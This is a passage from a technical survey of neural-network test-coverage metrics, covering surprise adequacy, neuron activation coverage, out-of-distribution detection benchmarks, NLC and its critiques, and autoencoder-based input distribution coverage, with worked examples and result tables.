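| Lowest three quarters | 26.4% | 27.7% |
| Full range | 27.7% | 28.9% |

The 2018 abstract reports an improvement of "up to 77.5%", which is the relative increase from 15.6% to 27.7%. The difference is 12.1 percentage points, and it shrank to 4.3 in the repeat. The 2018 result also depended on which version of surprise was used. With the likelihood version, the full range gave the lowest accuracy of the four ranges on the same attack, at 23.7%.

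More basically, the experiment cannot show that choosing images by surprise beats choosing at random, because drawing at random from the full range is the same as choosing at random among all adversarial images below the bound. It can show that leaving out the more surprising images hurts. It is also a weak test of whether images can be too surprising, since all the images were altered versions of relevant pictures.

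The journal study covers more datasets and networks. Drawing retraining images from the full range of surprise scores gave the best result 39 times, against 11, 8 and 8 times for the narrower ranges, but the differences were mostly small. On CIFAR-100, retraining slightly reduced accuracy on FGSM images whichever range was used. Kim and colleagues withdrew much of their earlier claim and now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining. A high score shows that an input is unlike the training data, but other inputs may be more useful for improving the network.

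They do maintain that surprise predicts errors. On all the image datasets they tried, including ImageNet, accuracy was lower on more surprising test images.

### Mahalanobis distance

Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, introduced a third version in a study of image segmentation for self-driving cars. It summarises the training traces by their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each neuron varies and how neurons vary together:

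Mahalanobis surprise = √((*a*(*x*) − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *C*<sup>−1</sup> (*a*(*x*) − *μ*))

If neurons vary independently, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a trace is from the mean, scaling each neuron's difference by its standard deviation. If one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1, a trace that differs from the mean by 10 only in the first neuron scores 1, while one that differs by 10 only in the second scores 10.

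In the driving study, surprise correlated with the network's performance, so engineers could estimate performance on unlabelled images. Kim and colleagues report that this cut labelling costs by up to 50% with negligible inaccuracy. Measuring accuracy on only the most surprising images is a different method, and it gave very poor estimates in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The Mahalanobis version is fast because it needs only the mean and the covariance matrix once these have been computed, and the journal study recommends it for general use. However, it models each class as a single cluster. If a class has two clusters, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, a trace halfway between them could get a surprise of 0 even though no training image lies near it.

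The three versions are not always interchangeable. In the journal study, the rank correlations between them were at least 0.67 on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-10, the distance version had a correlation of only 0.10 with the likelihood version and 0.23 with the Mahalanobis version. A tester who switched from the distance version to either of the others on CIFAR-10 would get a largely different list of surprising images.

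### Cost and sensitivity to settings

The distance version compares each test with a large number of training traces, which makes it slow on big datasets. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, rewrote the code without changing the results, cutting the time to score the 10,000 MNIST test images on a desktop computer from 132 seconds to 4. They also found that a random third of the training data was enough to detect adversarial images almost as well as before, and that more elaborate ways of choosing the sample brought no clear benefit.

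Scores based on a small sample of the training data can be unreliable when there are many classes. In the journal study, rankings based on 10% of the training data mostly stayed close to the original rankings, but the correlation for the Mahalanobis version on CIFAR-100 was only 0.64, and the likelihood version failed altogether. A 10% sample of CIFAR-100 has about 50 images per class, too few to estimate the covariances of a layer with 64 neurons.

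On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, the Mahalanobis version took over four hours with all the data. With 30% of the data, it took 78 minutes and produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.96 with the full-data ranking. With 10%, it took 27 minutes and the correlation fell to 0.75. Most of the time is spent running the training images through the network, which would still be necessary with a better surprise formula.

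*Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) describes how a team at the camera maker Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other metrics and chose another, partly because the calculation did not scale to its data. The calculation also needs the training data, which a tester may not have. In *DANDI* (2025), Kim and Yoo replace the training data with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They report that the resulting scores prioritise inputs as effectively as the original ones when testing networks with deliberately introduced faults.

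Settings are a harder problem than speed, because testers have no reliable rule for choosing them:

- **Layer.** Researchers often assume that the last hidden layer is the most informative. In the journal study it was best at detecting adversarial images in only 17 of 57 cases, and the best layer depended on the attack.
- **Dropped neurons.** On MNIST, the likelihood version had a ROC-AUC of 69% against the CW attack with all 128 neurons of a layer. Without the 8 neurons that varied least it was 34%, and without the 17 that varied least it was 64%.
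- **Training run.** Weiss and colleagues trained the same MNIST network 100 times. The likelihood version's ROC-AUC on FGSM images ranged from 88% to 96%, while the distance version's varied by only about two points.

Results vary between training runs, so a difference of a few points on one trained network is weak evidence that one score is better than another.

### How well the training data cover a neuron's state

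In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) also compare inputs with the training data, but one neuron at a time. They measure which of each neuron's possible states the training data cover, whereas ordinary neuron coverage measures which neurons the tests cover. An input is suspicious if it puts many neurons in states that the training data rarely produced.

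A neuron's state combines its output with its influence on the decision:

state<sub>*i*</sub> = *σ*(*α* · *z<sub>i</sub>* · ∂*D*/∂*z<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's output. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's predicted probabilities, so it is zero when the network gives every class the same probability. Its derivative with respect to *z<sub>i</sub>* measures how a small change in the neuron's output would change *D*. The function *σ*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and *α* controls how steeply. A neuron with no influence on the prediction has a state of 0.5, however active it is.

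To estimate coverage, Liu and colleagues run a sample of training images through the network and record how often each state occurs. If *κ<sub>i</sub>* is the density of neuron *i*'s states over these images, the coverage of a state is:

coverage<sub>*i*</sub>(state) = min(*κ<sub>i</sub>*(state), *r*) / *r*

The setting *r* is the density that counts as full coverage. In practice, Liu and colleagues divide each neuron's range of states into bins and count the training images in each bin. Suppose 50 images count as full coverage, and a new input puts a layer's three neurons in bins with 80, 20 and 0 training images. The neurons' coverage is then 1, 0.4 and 0, and the input's score for the layer is the average, 0.47. Liu and colleagues add up the scores of several layers and flag inputs whose total is below a threshold.

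In one layer of an ImageNet network, including influence raised the ROC-AUC for detecting out-of-distribution images from 89.4% with the neurons' outputs alone to 94.6% with the full formula. But because the score is an average over single neurons, an input that combines common states in a new way still gets a full score. Surprise adequacy can detect such combinations because it compares whole traces.

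### Detecting images from other sources

Liu and colleagues tested the score on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark in which a detector must separate a network's normal test images from images of other things. The other images were MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and scenes for the CIFAR networks, and plants and animals, textures, and assorted photographs for the ImageNet networks.

The table gives the average ROC-AUC for neuron activation coverage and three of the 21 methods it was compared with. ViM combines the network's output scores with a measure of how unusual its activations are. KNN uses the distance to nearby training traces. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score from the output. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

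| Training data and network | Neuron activation coverage | ViM | KNN | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 82.4% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 95.3% | 92.7% | 90.2% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 93.2% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 51.6% |

Neuron activation coverage had the best average on each of the three datasets. ASH was slightly better on ResNet-50 alone, but barely better than guessing on the vision transformer.

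A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still make many errors. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector also accepted 18.3% of the outliers on CIFAR-10 and 40.1% on CIFAR-100. Its lead over other methods was smaller on outliers that resemble the training data. With CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, neuron activation coverage scored 90.9% and KNN 90.6%. In one case, separating CIFAR-100 images from scenes, its ROC-AUC was only 73.1%, compared with 83.4% for a variant of Mahalanobis distance.

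The results also depend on tuning. Liu and colleagues chose three settings for each of four layers, using a validation set that included outliers. The benchmark allows this, but someone deploying a detector may not know what outliers to expect. With one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, raising *α* from 100 to 1,000 cut the ROC-AUC from 93.2% to 54.7%.

Almost all the outliers in these tests belong to none of the network's classes, so the tests are poor evidence of whether the score would detect a shift in which the classes stay the same, such as a change to tumour slides from a new hospital.

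### Estimating how well a model will generalise

Liu and colleagues also use the training data's coverage to evaluate the network itself. They average each neuron's coverage over all states from 0 to 1, then average over the neurons:

model score = (1/*N*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> coverage<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) d*s*

They hypothesized that a network with more uncovered states could have more hidden errors on new data. They tested this on four datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which a network might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then classify sketches. They saved the network every 300 training steps and used the score to pick the best version, instead of the usual method of picking the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training sources.

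| Network | Rank correlation with accuracy on the new source: usual method → model score | Accuracy of the chosen version: usual method → model score | Best available version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 61.8% → 62.5% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 68.3% → 68.5% | 70.7% |
| ViT-T/16 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 61.2% → 61.7% | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 → 0.41 | 73.0% → 74.1% | 76.2% |

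The model score did better on average for every network, but it raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. It also depends partly on the usual method, since Liu and colleagues chose its settings so that it agreed with held-out accuracy.

These results are compatible with the negative findings of Dong and colleagues. Liu and colleagues measured the coverage of the training data at different stages of one training run, whereas Dong and colleagues measured the coverage of test images across separately trained networks.

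### Newer detectors

The table above shows how much a detector's performance can depend on the network's design. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) explain part of the reason in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ASH and a related method, SCALE, rescale activations by a ratio of sums. This works if activations are never negative, as with ReLU, but many recent networks use other activation functions. SCALE's ROC-AUC was 90.4% on ResNet-50 and 68.6% on ViT-B/16.

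The paper's own method sorts the activations in the last hidden layer by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank in the training data. The classifier then computes its output from these averages. The method has no settings to tune. It was less accurate than SCALE on ResNet-50, at 86.6%, but much more accurate on ViT-B/16, at 81.5%.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) splits a network's activations into a part that matters for the classification and a part that hardly does, and uses both to detect out-of-distribution inputs. On ResNet-50, this raised the ROC-AUC by only 0.64 percentage points over the closest earlier method, but reduced the share of accepted outliers by 6.87 points.

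*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also extends neuron activation coverage to networks that predict numbers. The method was the best of three in six of ten experiments. The test was easy, because the outliers were ordinary data shifted by about four standard deviations, and the researchers tuned the method on outliers of the same kind.

In September 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much harder test, made up of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled an electric ray. Other benchmarks take their outliers from separate collections, so a detector may partly be recognising differences in how people gathered the images, a clue that this test removes.

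Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including neuron activation coverage, on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the best detector for each network still accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the outliers, compared with 95% for random guessing. Versions of Mahalanobis distance that first scale every trace to the same length performed best on six of the eight networks.

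## Covering the distribution of activations or of inputs

The counting criteria and surprise coverage depend on where the tester sets the boundaries between targets. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) avoid this with neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely a test set spreads the activations of each layer. Other researchers ignore the tested network and measure how well the tests cover the inputs it might receive.

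### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues argue that a threshold discards most of the information about a neuron's behavior. A neuron below the threshold still affects the network's output, unlike a line of code that never runs. Counting neurons one at a time also hides whether their activations tend to rise together or move in opposite directions.

They also found, as Usman and colleagues did, that the scores depend heavily on the chosen settings. From these complaints and some practical concerns they derive eight requirements. A coverage criterion should:

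1. describe the continuous output of each neuron precisely
2. measure how neurons vary together
3. analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed
4. take account of density, meaning which outputs are common and which are rare
5. be able to use what the training data reveal about the network
6. run as matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly
7. update cheaply when a new test arrives
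8. have no settings to choose

Yuan and colleagues judge that NLC meets all eight of their requirements and that none of twelve earlier criteria does. They wrote the list to motivate NLC, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The list also omits the properties that software engineers expect of any coverage score: adding tests never lowers it, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and it has a known maximum.

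### How NLC is computed

NLC starts from the variance of each neuron, which is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. For two neurons, the covariance is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix of a layer with *m* neurons contains the covariance of every pair, with the variances on its diagonal. The score is:

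layer score = (1 / *m*²) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |cov(*i*, *j*)|

NLC = sum of the layer scores

Dividing by *m*² keeps a layer from scoring higher just because it has more neurons. The absolute values stop negative covariances from cancelling positive ones.

Suppose that one layer of the network that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car has only the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron. An ordinary face produces the activations (1, 0) and a red car produces (0, 1). Across these two inputs, each neuron has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.25. The absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to 1, so the layer score is 1/4, or 0.25.

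The program doesn't have to store old activations. To add *b* new tests to *a* earlier ones, it needs only the mean activations *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of each batch:

*Σ*<sub>new</sub> = (*a* · *Σ<sub>A</sub>* + *b* · *Σ<sub>B</sub>*) / (*a* + *b*) + *ab* · (*μ<sub>A</sub>* − *μ<sub>B</sub>*)(*μ<sub>A</sub>* − *μ<sub>B</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> / (*a* + *b*)²

The first part averages the spread within the two batches, and the second adds the distance between their means. NLC took 4.4 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet50, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and 432.5 seconds for distance-based surprise coverage.

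### A score that depends on the order of the tests

Variance can fall when a tester adds tests. In their 2026 critique of NLC, Kim and colleagues give the example of two tests that produce activations of +10 and −10 in one neuron, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did.

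Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they ignore any new input that doesn't raise the score. But this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the +10 and −10 tests come first, the score is 100 and the program ignores the other two. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the score is 25, and the other two raise it to a final score of 62.5.

To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues computed NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders. The table shows how far the lowest result was below the highest:

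| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

An error of 10% could easily reverse the ranking of two test sets with similar scores, or hide the effect of adding a few hundred images, but it would not reverse the ranking if one set scored twice as high as the other.

NLC also has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues argue that a score of 100% would give false comfort, since nobody can yet eliminate mispredictions. They add that neuron coverage can reach 100% on the training data alone, after which it can't guide further testing. They advise pushing NLC as high as possible. Kim and colleagues reply that a developer following this advice would never know when to stop.

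Both objections are fair, and they reflect conflicting aims. Fixed targets give a score a maximum and make it independent of order, but someone has to choose them, which violates the requirement that the score have no settings. Kim and colleagues think a continuous score based on volume might keep the expected properties, but they warn that it could be hard to compute and would not translate naturally into a percentage.

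### What the sum of covariances leaves out

Suppose we add the clown, which activates both neurons (1, 1), to the face and the car. Each neuron's variance falls from 0.25 to 0.22, the covariance shrinks from −0.25 to −0.11, and the layer score drops from 0.25 to 0.17. The clown therefore adds no coverage under NLC, just as it adds none under neuron coverage. The score is based on the sum of absolute covariances, so a strong relationship between neurons raises it whether the relationship is positive or negative. The face and the car made the two neurons look perfectly opposed, and a picture that breaks this relationship, as the clown does, can lower the score.

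This is a tiny constructed case, and in a large test set one image hardly changes the covariances. But it points to a weakness in how NLC meets the requirement about neurons varying together. Kim and colleagues criticise the same step, noting that the sum counts each covariance twice, because the matrix is symmetric, and that layers with different structures can get the same score. In one of their examples, three neurons each have a variance of 4. If the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, and so do the second and third, the matrix entries add up to 16. They also add up to 16 if only the first and third covary, with a covariance of 2.

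They propose replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill, much as geometric diversity does for image features. The determinant is 56 for the first of these layers and 48 for the second. In the clown example, adding the clown to the test set raises the determinant from 0 to 0.04, because the activations no longer lie on a single line.

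The determinant takes more computation, and it is zero if any neuron never varies or if there are no more tests than neurons, so a layer with 2,048 neurons would need at least 2,049 tests to score above zero. Adding tests can also lower the determinant, since for a single neuron it is the variance. Kim and colleagues accept that the determinant would not fix the basic problems.

Neither version handles density well. If half of a neuron's activations are near −10 and half near +10, an input that produces 0 falls in an empty region. A tester would want to see such rare behaviour, but the input lowers the variance, so NLC does not count it.

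Another problem is that the last step, adding up the layers, lets one layer dominate. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total for every network and dataset, so NLC was in effect a score for that layer. Yuan and colleagues meant to include all the layers, though one could defend the result because researchers often pick the deepest layer anyway.

How much each layer counts toward NLC is also partly arbitrary. If all the weights and biases of a hidden layer in a ReLU network are multiplied by 10 and the weights leading out of it are divided by 10, the network gives the same outputs, but that layer's contribution to NLC becomes 100 times as large. Scores from different networks are therefore not comparable. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, although one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower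 on others.

### Are noisy copies a less diverse test set?

Nobody knows the true coverage of a test set, so Yuan and colleagues built test sets whose order they thought was obvious. They picked 100 test images at random and made copies with faint random noise, 10,000 copies for one test set and 100,000 for another. They expected a good criterion to rank the ordinary test set first, the 100,000 copies second and the 10,000 copies last. These are the results for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, counting only what each test set adds to the training data:

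| Criterion | 10,000 ordinary images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15 points | 4.54 points | 2.52 points |
| k-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 8.52 points | 28.37 points | 26.96 points |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 489 buckets | 3,478 buckets | 831 buckets |

Only NLC gave the expected order here, and it did so for all three networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the other criteria respond to the number of images or their strangeness, not their diversity.

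Kim and colleagues object that noisy copies of an image look alike to a person but may be quite different to a network. To test this, they compared histograms of activation values, using a measure of divergence that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images had an average divergence of 0.00006 from the full test set. When all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar images, the average divergence was 0.011, nearly 200 times as high. By this measure, noisy copies of 100 random images keep most of the diversity of the 10,000 images in the test set.

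The counterexample is weaker than the objection. A random sample of 100 images will match the full test set's average on almost any measure, so the comparison mainly shows that the sample is representative. Kim and colleagues add a second measure, under which 40 images are enough to represent all 10,000, but a tester looking for rare mistakes would still want to keep the other 9,960.

Yuan and colleagues' ranking places the larger set of copies higher, although both sets come from the same 100 images. It therefore rewards quantity, the fault they find in other criteria, and this objection doesn't depend on any theory of diversity. NLC has the same fault, since on ImageNet ten times as many copies increased NLC by about eight to ten times as much.

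A less prominent experiment better separates the number of inputs from their variety. Yuan and colleagues fed different sets of random inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. For the version trained on CIFAR-10, 3,200 inputs spread over all ten classes gave an NLC of 654, while 16,000 inputs from only five classes gave 281. Top-10 neuron coverage was higher for the five-class set, at 58.5% compared with 48.3%. In this experiment, NLC responded to the variety of classes even though the less varied set had five times as many inputs.

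For future comparisons, Kim and colleagues suggest building a sequence of test sets in which each contains the previous one, so that their order is uncontroversial, and checking how strongly each criterion responds. They also recommend planting faults in networks and measuring whether test sets with higher coverage find more of them.

### NLC as a guide for generating tests

A score that is unreliable for deciding when to stop may still be useful for steering a search. Yuan and colleagues started from 1,000 test images and repeatedly applied random transformations, keeping a new image if it raised the score. Kim and colleagues consider this part of the study well designed. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10:

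| Guidance | Images kept | Share misclassified | Fréchet distance from natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 47% | 186 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 59% | 177 |
| Top-50 neuron patterns | 9,380 | 64% | 170 |
| NLC | 10,000 | 87% | 168 |

On ImageNet, the network misclassified 99.8% of the images found with NLC and 64% of those found without guidance. The NLC images also looked slightly more natural than the others, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues had found that increasing neuron coverage made images less natural.

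The comparison with unguided search is somewhat uneven. A guided search could try up to 50 transformations before keeping an image, and it could change the pixels only within a set limit. The unguided search kept the first transformed image and had no such limit. Still, the large differences between the guided searches suggest that the choice of score matters for finding errors.

### Do generated tests belong to the training distribution?

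A test generator can raise coverage with images that the network was never meant to handle. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked how often this happens in tests from DeepXplore and two other generators, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DLFuzz needs only one network, and DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic analysis.

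Dola and colleagues judged whether tests were valid with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the tested network, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. They called a test invalid if the autoencoder gave it too low a probability of being rebuilt. They chose the limit that best separated real test images from images in a different dataset, such as pictures of clothing when the tested network classified digits. With this limit, the autoencoder wrongly rejected 0.3% of real MNIST images and 2.4% of real SVHN images.

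Across eight networks for MNIST and SVHN, an average of 42% of the generated tests were invalid. The share varied widely with the kind of change. On MNIST, over 90% of DeepXplore's images with a covered rectangle were invalid, compared with under 1% of those with small dark patches. Every test from DeepConcolic was invalid.

Invalid tests can raise neuron coverage even though they are useless by this standard. In one case, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons in LeNet-1 (69%), and adding the first 100 invalid tests raised the total to 42 (81%).

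Dola and colleagues also compared valid and invalid tests on neuron coverage and three of the DeepGauge criteria. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones. This figure is inflated because it includes DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. For the other two tools, the same was true in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), and five of those 38 were ties at zero. The numbers of valid and invalid tests also differed. The results support the more modest conclusion that coverage scores don't penalise invalid tests.

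The number of tests classified as invalid depends on the generative model used. The autoencoder classified between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST tests as invalid for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues switched to PixelCNN++, it classified all of them as invalid.

They then added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured images resembling the training data. The new version found over five times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, with at least as much neuron coverage. But they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check whether the tests were valid, so we would expect more of them to pass.

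"Invalid" here means unlike the training data, and such inputs can still be relevant. For example, a camera with something stuck to its lens produces pictures with a covered patch. A filter that removes everything unfamiliar may remove the most important tests of how a network copes with distribution shift. Dola and colleagues' method is therefore best suited to checking behaviour within the training distribution.

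### Combinations of learned features

The autoencoder's compressed numbers can also serve as coverage targets. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, treat each number as a feature of the image and count combinations of feature values. Software engineers test combinations of program settings in the same way, because many faults appear only when two or three settings interact. The procedure is:

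1. Train a variational autoencoder on the training images, in a way that pushes each feature towards a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Drop features that hardly change from image to image.
3. Discard tests that an out-of-distribution detector rejects.
4. Encode the remaining tests, and discard any whose features, taken together, would be extremely unlikely under the normal distribution.
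5. Cut the range of each feature into bins of equal probability.
6. Count the combinations of bins that the tests reach, and divide by the number of possible combinations.

With *k* features, *p* bins and combinations of *t* features at a time, the number of targets before removing impossible ones is:

C(*k*, *t*) · *p<sup>t</sup>*

C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* features out of *k*. With three features, five bins per feature and *t* = 2, there are 3 × 5² = 75 targets. The bin borders are −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84, so an image with the features (−0.5, 1.2, 0.1) falls in bins 2, 5 and 3. It covers three targets: bin 2 of the first feature with bin 5 of the second, bin 2 of the first with bin 3 of the third, and bin 5 of the second with bin 3 of the third. Covering all 75 targets takes at least 25 images, while testing every combination of bins across all three features would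 take 125.

Unlike an inactive neuron, an uncovered combination can be decoded into a picture that shows the tester what kind of image is missing. Dola and colleagues show this with dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background, for which the autoencoder learned five features. Dividing each feature into four bins and covering the features one at a time gives 20 targets. Of four test images, the detector rejected one that was entirely black, and the other three covered 11 targets, or 55%. Two decoded images covered the remaining nine. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) develops this into a generator, CIT4DNN, whose tests reach 100% coverage under the criterion.

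Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl define a related criterion, manifold combination coverage, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. It requires tests to cover every combination of bins across all the features, so *k* features with *p* bins each give *p<sup>k</sup>* targets. That is 100 for two features with ten bins each, but about 10<sup>81</sup> for some of the autoencoders that Dola and colleagues used. Covering only combinations of two or three features keeps the number manageable.

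Byun and colleagues also give reasons for using a score that doesn't depend on the network. Developers retrain networks constantly, and every change alters neuron coverage. With sigmoid activation functions, whose output is always positive, a single image gives nearly 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. An equally accurate network with a different activation function may score much lower on the same tests. In experiments on nine networks, Byun and colleagues found their criterion better than network-based ones for building test sets that resemble the expected inputs, though these sets found slightly fewer failures.

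### Comparing it with network-based criteria

In most of their experiments, Dola and colleagues used 20 bins and combinations of three features. This gives even their smallest MNIST autoencoder, with six features, 160,000 targets. They compared input distribution coverage with six activation-based criteria. They started from the full test sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and added, one batch at a time, 1,000 tests produced by DeepXplore, DLFuzz or one of DeepTest's transformations, leaving out those the detector rejected.

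Input distribution coverage rose by less than one percentage point in 5 of 25 cases, compared with 8 for distance-based surprise coverage and 19 for strong neuron activation coverage. It rose significantly more than neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage and likelihood-based surprise coverage, but not significantly more than distance-based surprise coverage or strong neuron activation coverage.

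However, a larger rise doesn't make a criterion better at finding errors. Dola and colleagues chose 20 bins so that the ordinary test sets would leave at least a fifth of the targets uncovered, which gave the score room to rise. The experiment also lacks a comparison with equal numbers of new ordinary images.

They report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between input distribution coverage and the number of misclassified images in a test set. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each test set contained the previous one plus more images, so both coverage and the number of errors could only go up. The number of images would have correlated with the errors just as well. Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing test sets of equal size.

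The size of the test set strongly affects the score. Each image covers one combination of bins for every group of three features, or 1/8,000 of the targets. If images fell into the bins evenly and at random, 10,000 of them would cover about 71% of the targets, regardless of what they showed. The MNIST test set covers 59%.

The best evidence that the score measures more than the size of the test set comes from Dola and colleagues' experiments on dSprites, where the true features are known and can be controlled. They compared adding a batch of images with a new feature value, such as a new shape, with adding about nine times as many images with familiar values. The smaller batch raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

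They also split the MNIST test set into digits that lean left and digits that lean right. Input distribution coverage was 36% for the left-leaning digits and 33% for the right-leaning ones, against 59% for the whole set. Mutation testing, which plants faults in copies of a network and counts how many the tests detect, gave 100% for the left-leaning digits, the same as for the whole set, and 93% for the right-leaning ones. It would therefore not have revealed that a test set had no right-leaning digits. However, part of the drop in input distribution coverage must come from the smaller number of images, and a random half of the test set would have been a useful comparison.

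### What input distribution coverage can miss

The score depends on an autoencoder that someone must choose and train. Dola and colleagues tried four autoencoders for CIFAR-10, which had 11, 11, 25 and 63 usable features, so each gave a different set of combinations to cover. They recommend choosing the autoencoder whose features best match a normal distribution, because the method assumes that distribution. The features may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, which limits what a tester can learn from a missing combination.

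Anything the autoencoder fails to encode doesn't affect the coverage score. To save time on ImageNet, Dola and colleagues trained it on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, although the tested networks take 224 by 224 images. Details lost in the shrinking can change a network's output without affecting coverage. An autoencoder for X-rays might similarly fail to encode a small metal token that reveals which hospital took the image.

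The out-of-distribution detector accounts for over 99% of the running time because it retrains part of an autoencoder for each test. Scoring 10,000 images took from 2.25 to just over 3 hours, and a faster detector cut the longest of these times to 15 minutes. The choice of detector also affects which tests count, since three detectors accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of the same 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 tests.

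The detector matters most when the data shift. In the stars and moons example, stars never appeared at the top left during training. If the autoencoder had learned shape and position as separate features, "star, top left" would be an uncovered pair, and the tester would know which picture to add. But the detector might reject that picture because nothing like it was in the training data, leaving the pair uncovered.

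Even with a perfect autoencoder, input distribution coverage gives the same result for every network tested on the same images, so it can't direct a tester to a particular network's weaknesses.

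## Choosing neurons by how they carry over to new data

Finding a particular network's weaknesses requires looking at its activations. Neuron coverage does this, but it treats every neuron alike and misses new combinations of activations. Importance-driven coverage and transfer-knowledge coverage are meant to fix both problems. Each uses a small group of neurons, divides their activations into a few levels, and counts the combinations of levels that the tests produce. Importance-driven coverage uses the neurons with the most influence on the output, while transfer-knowledge coverage uses neurons that respond similarly to the training data and to a second dataset.

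### Finding influential neurons

Gerasimou and colleagues introduced importance-driven coverage with a tool called DeepImportance. It ranks the neurons in one layer by layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that neuron path coverage also uses. Working backwards from the output, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons of the previous layer, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum:

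relevance<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*a<sub>j</sub>* · *w<sub>jk</sub>* / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>* · *w<sub>ik</sub>*) · relevance<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the activation of neuron *j*, and *w<sub>jk</sub>* is the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *k* in the next layer. A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero.

Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 12 receives input from three neurons with activations of 4, 1 and 0, through weights of 0.5, 4 and 3. They contribute 2, 4 and 0 to its sum, so they get relevances of 4, 8 and 0, which still total 12. The neuron with an activation of 1 gets twice as much relevance as the one with an activation of 4 because its weight is eight times as large.

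DeepImportance adds up each neuron's relevance over the training images and keeps the few neurons with the highest totals. Gerasimou and colleagues kept 6 to 12 neurons from the last hidden layer in most of their experiments.

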